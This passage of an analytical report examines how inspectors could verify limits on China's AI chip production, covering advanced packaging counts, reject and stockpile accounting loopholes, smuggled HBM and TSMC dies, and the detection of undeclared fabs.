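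Packaging lines are therefore unlikely to limit Ascend production for long. In June 2026 TrendForce described China's access to both this kind of packaging and advanced processors as "severely constrained". For packaging, that could still be true while projects are unfinished or materials are short. But once the lines exist, their capacity will be a poor measure of how many AI chips they produce.

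### Evidence from machine sales

Sales of packaging machines are an even weaker guide. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company whose machines place and bond dies, reportedly rose from about 27% to 45% during 2025. If Besi's total sales had stayed level, its sales to China would have grown by two-thirds. But the share would have risen just as much if sales to China had stayed flat and sales everywhere else had fallen by 55%.

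Even if Chinese orders for bonding machines did surge, that would not show a surge in AI chip production, because packaging companies also use the machines for phone, car and memory chips. They may install a machine months after it arrives, and buyers who fear tighter export controls have good reason to order early. The Besi figure is consistent with a rapid expansion of advanced packaging in China, but it can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

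Besi's main products also seem to fall outside the American controls. Epoch lists controls on tools for making vertical connections but none on bonders. Silicon interposers also have these connections, so the controls affect how China makes interposers more than how it mounts dies on them.

Whether a sale needs a US licence can depend more on the buyer than on the type of machine. The US Commerce Department put SJ Semiconductor on its Entity List in December 2020, so suppliers need a licence to sell the company anything that US export rules cover. A packaging company that isn't on the list could buy an uncontrolled bonder without a licence. SJ Semiconductor is testing Chinese machines for grinding and cutting wafers. The more of them it adopts, the less useful foreign sales records will be for estimating its capacity.

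### Following a unit through the plant

Inspectors would first draw a boundary around the plant and count everything already inside it, including half-finished packages. They would then record what crosses the boundary.

Compute dies may arrive on whole wafers, since SJ Semiconductor's customers supply it with wafers. The company adds the microscopic metal bumps that connect each die to the interposer, and it also offers probe testing. If it tests Ascend wafers, the evidence of SMIC's yield is in SJ Semiconductor's records, and inspectors who stayed at SMIC would not see it.

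HBM stacks would be recorded by serial number when they arrive. Inspectors would also count the interposers, because a package of this type normally needs one, however many dies it holds. If another company makes the interposers, its shipment records provide a count that the packaging plant doesn't control. Once the dies and stacks are on the interposer, the plant mounts the assembly on a small circuit board called a substrate. As at SMIC, inspectors could check the plant's tracking records against packages they pick from the line.

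At final test, a machine powers up each package and runs it at full speed. SJ Semiconductor is developing its own test equipment for packages that draw up to 1,200 watts. A phone processor draws a few watts, so a bank of high-power test sockets is a good sign that a plant handles AI chips. The number of sockets also limits how many packages the plant can test. If a full test took, say, an hour, a million packages a year would keep about 115 sockets busy day and night. Inspectors could seal a meter to each socket and compare its running time with the test logs. To hide packages, a plant would have to test them somewhere else or ship them untested.

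Each package that passes would receive a serial number, engraved on the lid and stored permanently in the chip. A register would link that number to the wafer, the memory stacks and the test result. An unregistered chip found later in a data centre would be evidence of undeclared production, unless it was made before the agreement. Inspectors could therefore detect cheating that they had missed at the plant. If 100,000 unregistered chips were mixed in with 800,000 registered ones, checking 20 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. But China would presumably keep the unregistered chips in places that inspectors could not visit.

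Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar sequence. Inspectors first establish where AI chips are, for example by monitoring the plants that make them, and then keep the chips under observation. They also discuss chips that use a secret key to report their own location, and warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the report. Serial numbers can also be faked, and they are easier to copy than a key. To detect a copy, inspectors would have to find the same number in two places, which requires being able to read the numbers at both.

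The plant would ship units in boxes with numbered seals, and inspectors at the server factory would check that the seals were intact and that the contents matched the list. Incoming wafers and HBM stacks could be shipped the same way. Guards at the gates would help, but a hundred units would fit in a suitcase, so guards could not replace the count inside the plant.

### The reject loophole

Suppose a plant attempts a million 950DT packages in a year and declares that 80% of them worked, when the true figure was 90%.

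| | Declared | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute dies in | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| HBM stacks in | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Interposers in | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good units out | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Rejects out | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Compute dies out, in units and rejects | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Both columns balance, but the plant has listed 100,000 good units as rejects. Those units would add about 50,000 H100-equivalents to China's computing power and would be worth $2 billion at Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 per unit. The declared yield of 80% would not look suspicious, because Epoch uses the same figure in its own model.

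Inspectors can close the loophole by counting the rejects themselves. The plant would then have to show them 200,000 failed packages, but it has only 100,000. If it makes up the difference with good units and inspectors crush them, it gains nothing. It might hope to recover the good units before they are crushed, but half the pile would work, so testing just four packages on equipment the inspectors trust would give a 94% chance of finding a good one. Smaller lies take more tests to detect. If the true yield were 81%, 10,000 of the 200,000 supposed rejects would be good, and inspectors would need to test 45 for a 90% chance of finding one.

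A more determined plant would fill the gap with dummy chips built from faulty parts. It would need 200,000 dead compute dies, which is fewer than SMIC rejects in a month at the yields assumed earlier. It would also need 400,000 failed HBM stacks and another 100,000 interposers. The possibility of dummies is a good reason to destroy faulty dies and stacks at the plants that make them. It also makes the interposer count important, because the plant would have used 1.1 million interposers but declared only a million.

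As with imperfect dies, Huawei could keep packages that fail at full speed and use them as weaker chips. It would be better to count any package that can run AI calculations at all, and to treat it as a reject only once inspectors have seen it destroyed.

The plant's staff would know the real yield, since a test engineer would be very unlikely to mistake a 90% yield for an 80% one. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes could help verify claims about AI chip production, but staff might not tell a foreign inspector what they know.

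### Where a packaging count could fail

Inspectors can apply these checks only at plants they know about. Scher and Thiergart call the AI chip supply chain narrow and amenable to monitoring, which describes advanced processors and HBM better than it describes packaging. SJ Semiconductor's top five customers provide more than 90% of its revenue, according to TrendForce, so tracing its chips would be manageable. But other companies might package AI chips too. Silicon Integrity, founded in 2020, ranks only seventh among China's general-purpose packaging companies but already offers 2.5D and 3D packaging, according to The Bamboo Works' *Semiconductor firm Silicon Integrity Semiconductor applies for HK listing*. Much of its revenue still comes from older formats, and nothing links it to Ascend, but an inspector would have to establish that it wasn't packaging AI chips.

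A hidden packaging line could also be small. To produce 100,000 950DTs a year at an 80% yield, it would need to process about 420 packaging wafers a month, less than 3% of the capacity that SJ Semiconductor's larger project would add. If cost scaled with capacity, that project's budget implies the line would cost about $32 million. A small line would cost more per wafer, but even at five times that rate the total would be about $160 million, or 2% of the $7.3 billion that Patel and colleagues think Huawei spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

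A hidden packaging line might not take long to set up. In 2022, SJ Semiconductor was still building and qualifying its multi-chip process, and two years later the business was bringing in more than two billion yuan. A second line would benefit from what the company had already learned. But the hidden line would still need compute dies and HBM, and strict accounting at SMIC and the memory makers would keep it from getting them.

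If the 950PR's memory isn't HBM, Huawei may be able to connect the chip's parts through an ordinary substrate, which Chen and Li classify as conventional packaging. Many more plants could then package the chip, and a declaration that covered only 2.5D lines might leave out half of the Ascends that Epoch expects for 2026. The agreement would have to cover every plant that packages AI compute dies, whatever method it uses.

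Packages are also getting bigger. The largest silicon interposer that SJ Semiconductor makes in volume has about three times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. In the first half of 2026, the company finished developing a process for packages with six times that exposure area, and it is also working on a package the size of a whole wafer. Since Huawei's roadmap relies on putting more silicon into each package, the register would need to record each unit's serial number and the number and size of its compute dies.

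## Huawei's stockpiles, imported parts and records

Strict accounting at SMIC and the memory makers would keep new dies and HBM from reaching a hidden packaging line, but it would not cover parts Huawei already owns, which it has used to build many of its Ascends. In Epoch AI's model, 430,000 of the chips Huawei finishes in 2026 are 910Cs that use up its old stock of Samsung memory. At an 80% packaging yield, they need about 1.1 million compute dies, many of which may have been in storage before the year began. Inspectors who watched only SMIC and CXMT in 2026 could miss most of what went into these chips.

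Plants can also make parts long before those parts are used in finished chips. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected many of SMIC's Ascend dies to sit unused in 2025 because Huawei lacked the HBM to finish them. To work out Huawei's shipments from Chinese plants' output, inspectors need to know what Huawei had in stock at the start, what it bought and what it has left.

### What the teardowns found

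TechInsights (2025) finished its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025 and released them to subscribers, then published its main findings in October. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found parts from all three companies in multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the compute dies. The memory was an older generation of HBM. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports TSMC's reply that the die matched one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and was not newer production.

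Earlier that year, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. This is strong evidence of where those dies came from, but much weaker evidence about the rest of Huawei's output. The chips were not chosen at random, and even if ten randomly chosen chips all had TSMC dies, as many as a quarter of the chips in circulation could have had SMIC dies.

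Not every TSMC die in a Huawei chip was smuggled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, TSMC made dies for the original Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, when American restrictions ended the work. Inspectors would therefore need to identify a die's design as well as its maker.

### The TSMC dies

Patel, Nishball and Xie say that Huawei got around those restrictions by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. They put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel called the purchase of more than $500 million an allegation he had not been able to validate personally.

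Other estimates range from two to three million dies. Lennart Heim also estimated about three million, according to Tom's Hardware. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cited sources who said that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei still had all of them, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

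The same $500 million could have bought either number of dies. At an illustrative price of $10,000 a wafer, it would buy 50,000 wafers with 80 die sites each. TSMC would need a yield of about 72% to get 2.9 million working dies from them. At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, half the rate assumed in the earlier table, the yield would be 51%, or about 2.1 million dies. CSIS's sources may also have been counting only the dies left after Huawei used some in 2024. TSMC's shipping and test records could resolve most of this uncertainty, and the United States could ask for them without China's consent.

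In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026, assuming Huawei received no more of them. Patel, Nishball and Xie mention a rumour that TSMC wafers were still reaching Huawei through a different company, but say they couldn't verify it.

### The foreign memory

Most of Huawei's HBM stockpile, by contrast, was lawful for Chinese companies to buy. A US plan to restrict HBM sales to China leaked in August 2024, and CSIS argued that this gave Huawei ample time to stock up. The Commerce Department announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by the end of the month.

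According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in those four weeks. They count 11.4 million stacks directly from Samsung and 13 million in total, including other suppliers and routes. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* also describes Samsung as Huawei's main foreign source, with SK Hynix supplying less. Epoch starts from the same 13 million, so its figure is probably not an independent check on SemiAnalysis's.

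Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch models some of it lasting into 2026. Much of the difference may come from how they treat chips that Huawei made early in 2024. SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used about 9.8 million stacks, if every Ascend other than the 910C took four stacks and 80% of packages worked. If Huawei received 10.4 million of the 13 million stacks, as Epoch assumes, enough would remain for only about 60,000 910Cs. Epoch subtracts only the stacks Huawei used from late 2024 onwards, which leaves enough for 280,000. Purchase dates for the memory in the early chips would show which estimate is closer.

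A hidden stockpile of this size would be very hard to find. An HBM stack covers roughly 120 mm² and is about 0.7 mm thick. The 2.8 million stacks in Epoch's remainder therefore have a total volume of about a quarter of a cubic metre, and even packed in protective trays, they would fit in a small room.

Inspectors could at least tell old memory from new. The stockpile consists largely of 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation that suits the 910C but not the 950DT, which needs at least 24 GB per stack. The next chip in the series, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will still use a considerable share of Samsung and SK Hynix memory, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026). Huawei advertises up to 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth for the chip, which would require 21 HBM2E stacks at their maximum of about 0.46 TB/s each. If the report is right,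 Huawei must have a source of foreign memory besides the 2024 stockpile.

### Estimating smuggled memory

Patel, Nishball and Xie described one alleged route, in which CoAsia, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, shipped HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design services company. Faraday then had a packaging company mount the memory beside a cheap processor die and sent the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory by melting the solder. SemiAnalysis itself described the shipments as technically legal, because the controls covered HBM sold on its own but allowed chips containing it if their computing power was low enough. The claim that the companies designed these packages so that buyers could remove the memory remains an allegation.

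Epoch has no record of the memory itself, so it infers the amount from how far the two companies' revenue rose above its usual level. The result is speculative because Epoch assumes that the extra revenue came from restricted HBM and that the price was $15 a gigabyte.

Epoch's estimate of 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory for 2026 depends heavily on the assumed price of that memory. Those chips would need about 12 million gigabytes, allowing for packaging losses and for the fifth of the memory that Epoch assigns to other companies. At $15 a gigabyte, that is about $180 million of extra revenue. If the distributors charged $45, the same revenue would cover the memory for only about 27,000 chips.

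A price above $15 a gigabyte is plausible. Three people familiar with the market told Reuters that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, quotes a Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000, which is about $167 a gigabyte if it buys one 24 GB stack. But brokers further down the chain may take most of the markup, so the distributors' own price could still be close to $15 a gigabyte.

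The baseline may be a bigger problem in 2026, because ordinary memory prices rose so fast. If a distributor that usually earns $50 million a month sold the same goods at prices 57% higher, the increase CXMT's prices saw in a single quarter, its revenue would rise by $28.5 million a month. Epoch's method would count this as enough smuggled memory for about 150,000 950DTs a year, nearly twice Epoch's actual estimate, even if nothing had been smuggled. The baseline would have to rise with memory prices to avoid this.

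The type of memory is also uncertain. Epoch assumes the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, which the 950DT can use, but SemiAnalysis said the CoAsia route carried HBM2E. If the 2026 flow were also HBM2E, Huawei could use it to make about 60,000 more 910Cs but no 950DTs.

In 2025, SemiAnalysis judged that the CoAsia route had closed, partly because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. Stan's November 2026 article relays a report by The Information that smugglers were bringing HBM into China inside decoy processors and through Hong Kong. The method sounds similar, but the same companies may not have been involved.

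Huawei neither makes smuggled Nvidia chips nor buys them for its Ascends, so even a perfect account of Chinese production would leave them out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is three-quarters of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### The ledger inspectors would need

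Huawei is the only company that should know where all the parts for its chips came from and where the finished chips went. Inspectors would need its accounts in physical quantities, listed separately for each type of die, memory stack and finished chip. For each type, opening stock plus receipts should equal what Huawei sent to packagers, sold or scrapped, plus what remains in stock.

| Line in the ledger | Outside records that test it | Main weakness |
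| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stocks of dies, HBM and units | A physical count, plus TSMC's, Samsung's and SK Hynix's past shipments | Huawei could leave out a warehouse |
| Purchases, by supplier | Shipment records from SMIC, CXMT and foreign makers; customs data | Intermediaries can hide the real buyer |
| Parts that customers supply | Customers' purchase records and packagers' receipts | The parts never pass through Huawei's purchasing accounts |
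| Parts sent to packagers | Packagers' receipts, matched by serial number | Huawei could use a packager that it hasn't declared |
| Units and rejects returned | Final-test logs and the register of finished chips | The plant could pass off good units as rejects |
| Units sold | Buyers' invoices and delivery records | Resellers may not reveal where the chips went |
| Units kept | Inspections of Huawei's own data centres and stores | Huawei controls both the record and the site |
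| Closing stocks | Another physical count | It can match the ledger even if the opening figure was false |

The line for customers' parts may become more important, because Stan reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM. If a client buys memory from a broker and sends it straight to the packaging plant, Huawei's list of its own purchases can be complete and honest without including that memory. The finished chip would still be an Ascend, so an inspector who compared the number of Ascends with Huawei's memory purchases would find more chips than that memory could supply.

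Units can also move between the "sold" and "kept" lines. One of Reuters' sources said Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, had diverted chips earmarked for its own use to ByteDance, which expected 100,000 of them in 2026. Huawei could do the same, so inspectors would want the serial numbers of the units it kept. Without them, Huawei could report a sale from its internal stock when the buyer had received newly made chips.

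Financial accounts can provide a rough check on a company's declaration. Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's production for changes in their reported inventories. For unfinished chips, it assumes that half are bare compute dies and half already have memory and packaging, then divides the reported value by the average cost. Suppose a Chinese designer holds $500 million of unfinished chips, which cost $2,000 each as bare dies and $8,000 each with memory and packaging. Epoch's method would give an estimate of 100,000 chips, but the true number would be 250,000 if they were all bare dies and 62,500 if they all had memory and packaging. An estimate this rough can prompt questions about a declaration, but it can't replace a count.

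### Why the opening stock matters

Suppose an agreement limits Chinese plants to a million new Ascend 950 dies in its first year. Huawei has 200,000 in storage when the agreement begins but declares 600,000. Its ledger for the year could look like this.

| | Declared | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dies in stock at the start | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| New dies from Chinese plants | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
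| Dies sent to packagers | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Dies in stock at the end | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Both columns balance, and the packagers' receipts would match, but China would have made 400,000 dies over the limit. At an 80% packaging yield, that is enough for 160,000 units, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who counted the stock only at the end of the year would find exactly what Huawei said was there. The extra dies could come from false records at SMIC or from a plant inspectors didn't know about.

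If inspectors counted the stock on the first day, Huawei would have to show 600,000 dies. It could fill the gap with SMIC's rejects, which look like good dies, but two-thirds of the stock would then be faulty. Inspectors who tested three dies at random would have a 96% chance of finding a bad one. They could then seal the stock and record each withdrawal. They would also want to start before the agreement took effect. Samsung shipped seven million stacks in December 2024 ahead of an expected limit, and Huawei could likewise use a long negotiation to build up a real stock of dies.

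Huawei could also understate its stockpiles. If it left 400,000 dies and 800,000 suitable HBM stacks undeclared, it could make 160,000 950DTs at a hidden packaging line, and the accounts at SMIC and CXMT would still balance. Counting the parts in the declared warehouse wouldn't reveal this, because the undeclared parts would be stored elsewhere. Huawei would have an added reason not to declare smuggled parts, since listing them could expose it and its suppliers to legal action.

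To find such a gap, inspectors would have to work out how many parts Huawei had ever received and subtract those already used in chips. TSMC's records would give an upper limit on the number of foreign dies. Inspectors could open a random sample of 910Cs from data centres to estimate what share used them. A sample of 300 would give that share to within about six percentage points. If Huawei had made a million 910Cs, with two dies each, the estimate could be off by about 120,000 dies in either direction. Opening the chips destroys them, so the sample would cost roughly $5 million at the 110,000 yuan that Reuters' sources gave for a 910C board.

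The number of 950 dies is harder to reconstruct because no foreign company makes them. Inspectors would depend on SMIC's records from before the agreement, which it had no duty to keep for them. If SMIC had made five million Ascend dies by then and the reconstruction was off by 5%, Huawei could have 250,000 unaccounted-for dies, enough for 100,000 chips.

### The other designers

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and the smaller designers would need to keep the same kind of ledger. If Huawei received 80% of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks, other Chinese buyers received 2.6 million, and they have bought more since. The Standard reports that Chinese chipmakers in general have come to rely on the grey market. Without these ledgers, Huawei could claim to have sold Cambricon half a million stacks that it had kept, and inspectors could not check the claim against Cambricon's purchase records.

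Alibaba and Baidu would be harder to check in one respect, because both design AI chips and run large cloud businesses that can use them. Many of their chips may never be sold to an outside buyer, which would leave inspectors no buyer's invoices to compare with the ledger. Inspectors would instead have to read these chips' serial numbers in the companies' own data centres and match them to the packagers' register.

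## Finding plants that China has not declared

These records cover only the companies and plants that China has declared, so they would not include chips from a secret plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes secret plants from two other ways of making chips in secret. A declared plant could under-report its output, or it could run machines that China hasn't declared. The counts and samples described for SMIC and CXMT are meant to catch under-reporting. Finding secret plants and undeclared machines depends instead on what a production line needs and how much of that outsiders can see.

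### How large a secret plant would be

A secret processor plant can't be very small, because making even a few wafers a month requires at least one of every type of machine. Lithography machines are the most expensive. Suppose each wafer needs 40 passes through the best deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, and one machine handles 200 passes an hour and runs 70% of the time. That machine could process about 2,500 wafers a month. At the yields assumed for SMIC, that would be enough for roughly 680,000 Ascend 950s a year, or 340,000 H100-equivalents. A new plant would probably have lower yields, but even half that output would be about a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

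China could equip a secret plant with deep-ultraviolet lithography machines diverted from its fleet, which *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts at several hundred. A plant with one machine and three spares would take about 1% of the fleet, although not every machine is suitable for the finest layers.

Memory would be a bigger obstacle. To supply HBM for 680,000 Ascend 950DTs, a secret memory plant would have to process about 18,000 wafers a month, more than half of what SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote to HBM at the end of 2026. A secret processor plant would more likely make processors for the 950PR, whose memory CXMT could probably supply openly. China could package the chips on a small hidden line or perhaps in an ordinary packaging plant.

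The table gives rough requirements for a processor plant with a capacity of 2,500 wafers a month. The assumptions are round numbers for illustration. Small plants are less efficient than large ones, so the real figures could easily be twice as high.

| What the plant needs | Rough scale | Where outsiders might notice it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanroom | 5,000 m², at 2 m² per monthly wafer | Satellite images of construction and air-handling equipment |
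| Electricity | 7 MW, at 2,000 kWh per wafer | A substation, or the utility's records |
| Water | 800 m³ a day, at 10 m³ per wafer | A treatment plant, or discharge permits |
| Gases | A constant nitrogen supply, plus toxic process gases | Storage tanks and exhaust scrubbers |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | 300 litres a month, at 3 ml per coat | Suppliers' order books |
| Lithography machines | One, plus spares | Makers' sales and service records |
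| Skilled staff | Several hundred people | Job adverts, departures from SMIC, informants |

These numbers are modest. The cleanroom would be smaller than a football pitch, and the plant would use about as much water as 5,500 people do at home. Running the chips it makes in a year in data centres would take at least 340 MW, about 50 times as much power as the plant itself would use.

### What satellites can tell

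Satellite images would probably show a new plant being built, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching for this. Working out what a finished building makes is much harder, because plants for older chips, memory and display panels also have large cleanrooms, gas tanks and water treatment. A 7 nm-class line without extreme-ultraviolet machines needs much the same services as a 28 nm line, and the two can't be told apart by what is on the roof.

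The known Huawei-linked plants are a useful test of how well outsiders can detect chip plants. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building three more, possibly under other companies' names, according to TRT World's *China's Huawei building 'secret network for chips', trade group claims*. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reports that the alleged network had grown to 11 plants behind state-owned fronts by July 2026, and that Huawei denies the network exists. Outsiders found the buildings, but they still disagree about who controls some of them and whether the Guanlan plant makes processors or memory.

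Analysts have done better with China's nuclear weapons sites. At one complex in Sichuan, they concluded from extensive piping that workers handle hazardous materials there, according to Hindustan Times' *Satellite images from China show expansion of secret nuclear weapons facilities*. They believe China makes plutonium cores for warheads at another site, which has a 360-foot ventilation stack and a layout similar to that of warhead plants in other countries. A secret chip plant would be harder to identify because it could pass for one of China's many ordinary chip plants, whereas few civilian buildings look like a warhead plant.

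Electricity records would be more useful if China shared them, because a chip plant draws power day and night. But many other factories do too, and the plant's 7 MW draw would not stand out.

### What purchases and people can tell

Purchases of chipmaking equipment are a better lead to a secret plant than the building is. In testimony prepared for a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, McGuire (2025) put equipment at 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced plant. If a secret plant cost $1 billion to build, its equipment would cost $700–800 million, about a tenth of what SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei spent on such equipment in 2024. Lithography machines weigh many tonnes and come from very few makers, whose records could show how many machines they have sold to China and where their engineers service them.

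Trade data has worked less well for small goods. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is enough for roughly 540 H100s at $25,000 each, or less than 0.1% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling to China. The 50 shipments understate what trade records can reveal, because C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

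Combining more kinds of evidence gives better results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting. That is about 45% of its median estimate of the true total, but less than a fifth of its upper estimate. Investigators could collect much of this evidence outside China, but they would have fewer such sources on machines moved between two Chinese plants.

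China's own equipment industry makes purchases even harder to trace. Chinese plants can buy machines from Naura or SiCarrier without importing them, so those purchases don't appear in foreign customs data. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to restrict China's purchases and upgrades of older lithography machines. That would slow the growth in the number of machines China has, but if it also ended visits by foreign service engineers, the United States would lose one of its better sources of information on where the machines are.

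A secret plant could easily disguise its purchases by ordering its monthly 300 litres of photoresist and 2,500 blank wafers through SMIC. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the excess if they compared SMIC's purchases with its recorded production, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* suggests for declared plants. But they would miss a secret plant that bought its materials from a Chinese supplier outside the agreement.

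Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a covert chip supply chain, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. How well whistleblowing works depends almost entirely on how likely each person is to report the plant. If a plant employed 500 people and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99%. At 0.1% each, it would be 39%, and at 0.01%, 5%. The lower figures seem more realistic, because staff who reported a state secret to a foreign inspectorate would risk severe punishment in China. Over five years, however, a 0.1% annual chance per person would give a 92% chance of at least one report.

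Intelligence agencies may have sources that academics and journalists lack, including intercepted communications. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", so it evidently thinks their current means are incomplete.

### Using spare capacity in a known plant

China could avoid many of these risks by hiding production in a plant that is already known. A 28 nm plant has lithography machines, a cleanroom, gas supplies and trained staff. To make Ascend dies, it would also need SMIC's process and more machines for etching, coating and measuring wafers. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing that process to Hua Hong, which suggests that companies can transfer the knowledge, although learning to use it could take years.

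The extra production would also be almost invisible from outside. At SMIC's assumed yields, making 100,000 Ascend 950s a year would take about 365 wafers a month, roughly 1% of the total at a plant that processes 35,000 a month. Satellite images, electricity bills and water use couldn't reveal a change that small. The plant would need few new workers, and only some of them would need to know what the wafers carried.

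Inspectors inside the plant would have better options. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* proposes checking the building's design for secret rooms, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks at data centres. But a search for secret rooms would not find undeclared machines in a chip plant's main cleanroom, where they can stand among hundreds of similar machines that China has declared for other products.

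A register of lithography machines would help more. Inspectors could record each machine's serial number and location, then check that it was still there and that its exposure log matched the plant's declared production. China would have to list every plant with a suitable machine, including those it says make only 28 nm chips. The fleet is several hundred machines, so this would be manageable. The main gap would be new Chinese-made machines, so inspectors would also need to monitor the factories that build them.

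*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, recommends stricter rules for manufacturing equipment than for chips, because a plant can keep producing for many years. A particular concern is that a country might join the treaty, build a supply chain and then withdraw. The argument for stricter equipment rules also applies to a secret production line, because one diverted machine could add hundreds of thousands of chips every year.

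A halt would make spare capacity easier to check only at plants that closed entirely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm a shutdown. SMIC's plants would keep making phone chips, so neither method could confirm that they had stopped making Ascend chips.

### Whether the case against covert plants applies to China

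Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, go further than Scher and Thiergart. They say covert plants cannot now produce frontier AI chips because such plants would be too complex and large to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years.

They also argue that inspectors can track new chips because few companies can make the essential parts. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and ASML alone makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production at this small group of plants.

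That describes Nvidia's supply chain well, but China has been building its own to replace it. SMIC makes Ascend dies without extreme-ultraviolet machines, CXMT and XMC make HBM, and SJ Semiconductor has its own advanced packaging lines. Fedasiuk and Torres say China's older machines will "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. Washington therefore can't rely on TSMC or ASML to tell it how many Ascends China is making, or to stop production if a count proves wrong.

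China's supply chain is concentrated too, but that is less useful to the United States because the chain's main companies answer to the government whose compliance is in question. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't model how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. The chain may also become less concentrated as Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants begin production.

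Their point about complexity is stronger. A secret plant would still need hundreds of machines to work together on a process that SMIC has taken years to develop. If "frontier" means a chip as good as Nvidia's latest, China can't make one in an open plant, let alone a secret one. But an agreement would presumably cover weaker chips too, and a secret plant for the Ascend 950 would only have to copy a process that SMIC already uses.

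Koopmanschap and Barten assess what anyone might build in secret, but a state that already runs chip plants has advantages that a private group lacks. China can transfer SMIC's engineers, machines and recipes to a secret plant, and it can claim that a new building is for making older chips. It also doesn't need to hide the whole production chain, at least for the 950PR.

China probably couldn't build a complete secret supply chain, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in the next few years. A secret processor line is more plausible, especially in an existing plant, and Koopmanschap and Barten's argument isn't strong enough to rule it out. They suggest tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips, mainly as a precaution for later years, but an agreement with China would need this tracking from the start.

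### From a counting error to hidden computing power

A government that wanted a small number of extra chips would have little reason to build an undeclared plant, because it could hide them within the margin of error of the counts at SMIC or a packaging company. The table converts errors in the count of Huawei's 2026 output into computing power, using Epoch's modelled total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, but the last column uses an illustrative 2 kW because Ascend chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

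| Error in the count | Hidden H100-equivalents a year | Same amount in Ascend 950s | Power at 1 kW each | Power at 2 kW each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8,800 | 17,600 | 9 MW | 18 MW |
| 5% | 44,000 | 88,000 | 44 MW | 88 MW |
| 10% | 88,000 | 176,000 | 88 MW | 176 MW |

Deliberate errors would add up over several years, while honest ones would tend to cancel out. Hiding 1% of production a year for five years at the 2026 rate would yield as many chips as hiding 5% in a single year.

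How much this matters depends on what else the governments want to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban AI training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Running at 30% of their rated speed, 8,800 H100-equivalents would reach the lowest limit in four or five days and the highest in about 12 years. With 44,000, it would take about 21 hours and 2.4 years. A 1% error could therefore defeat a very strict limit on training but would barely affect a loose one.

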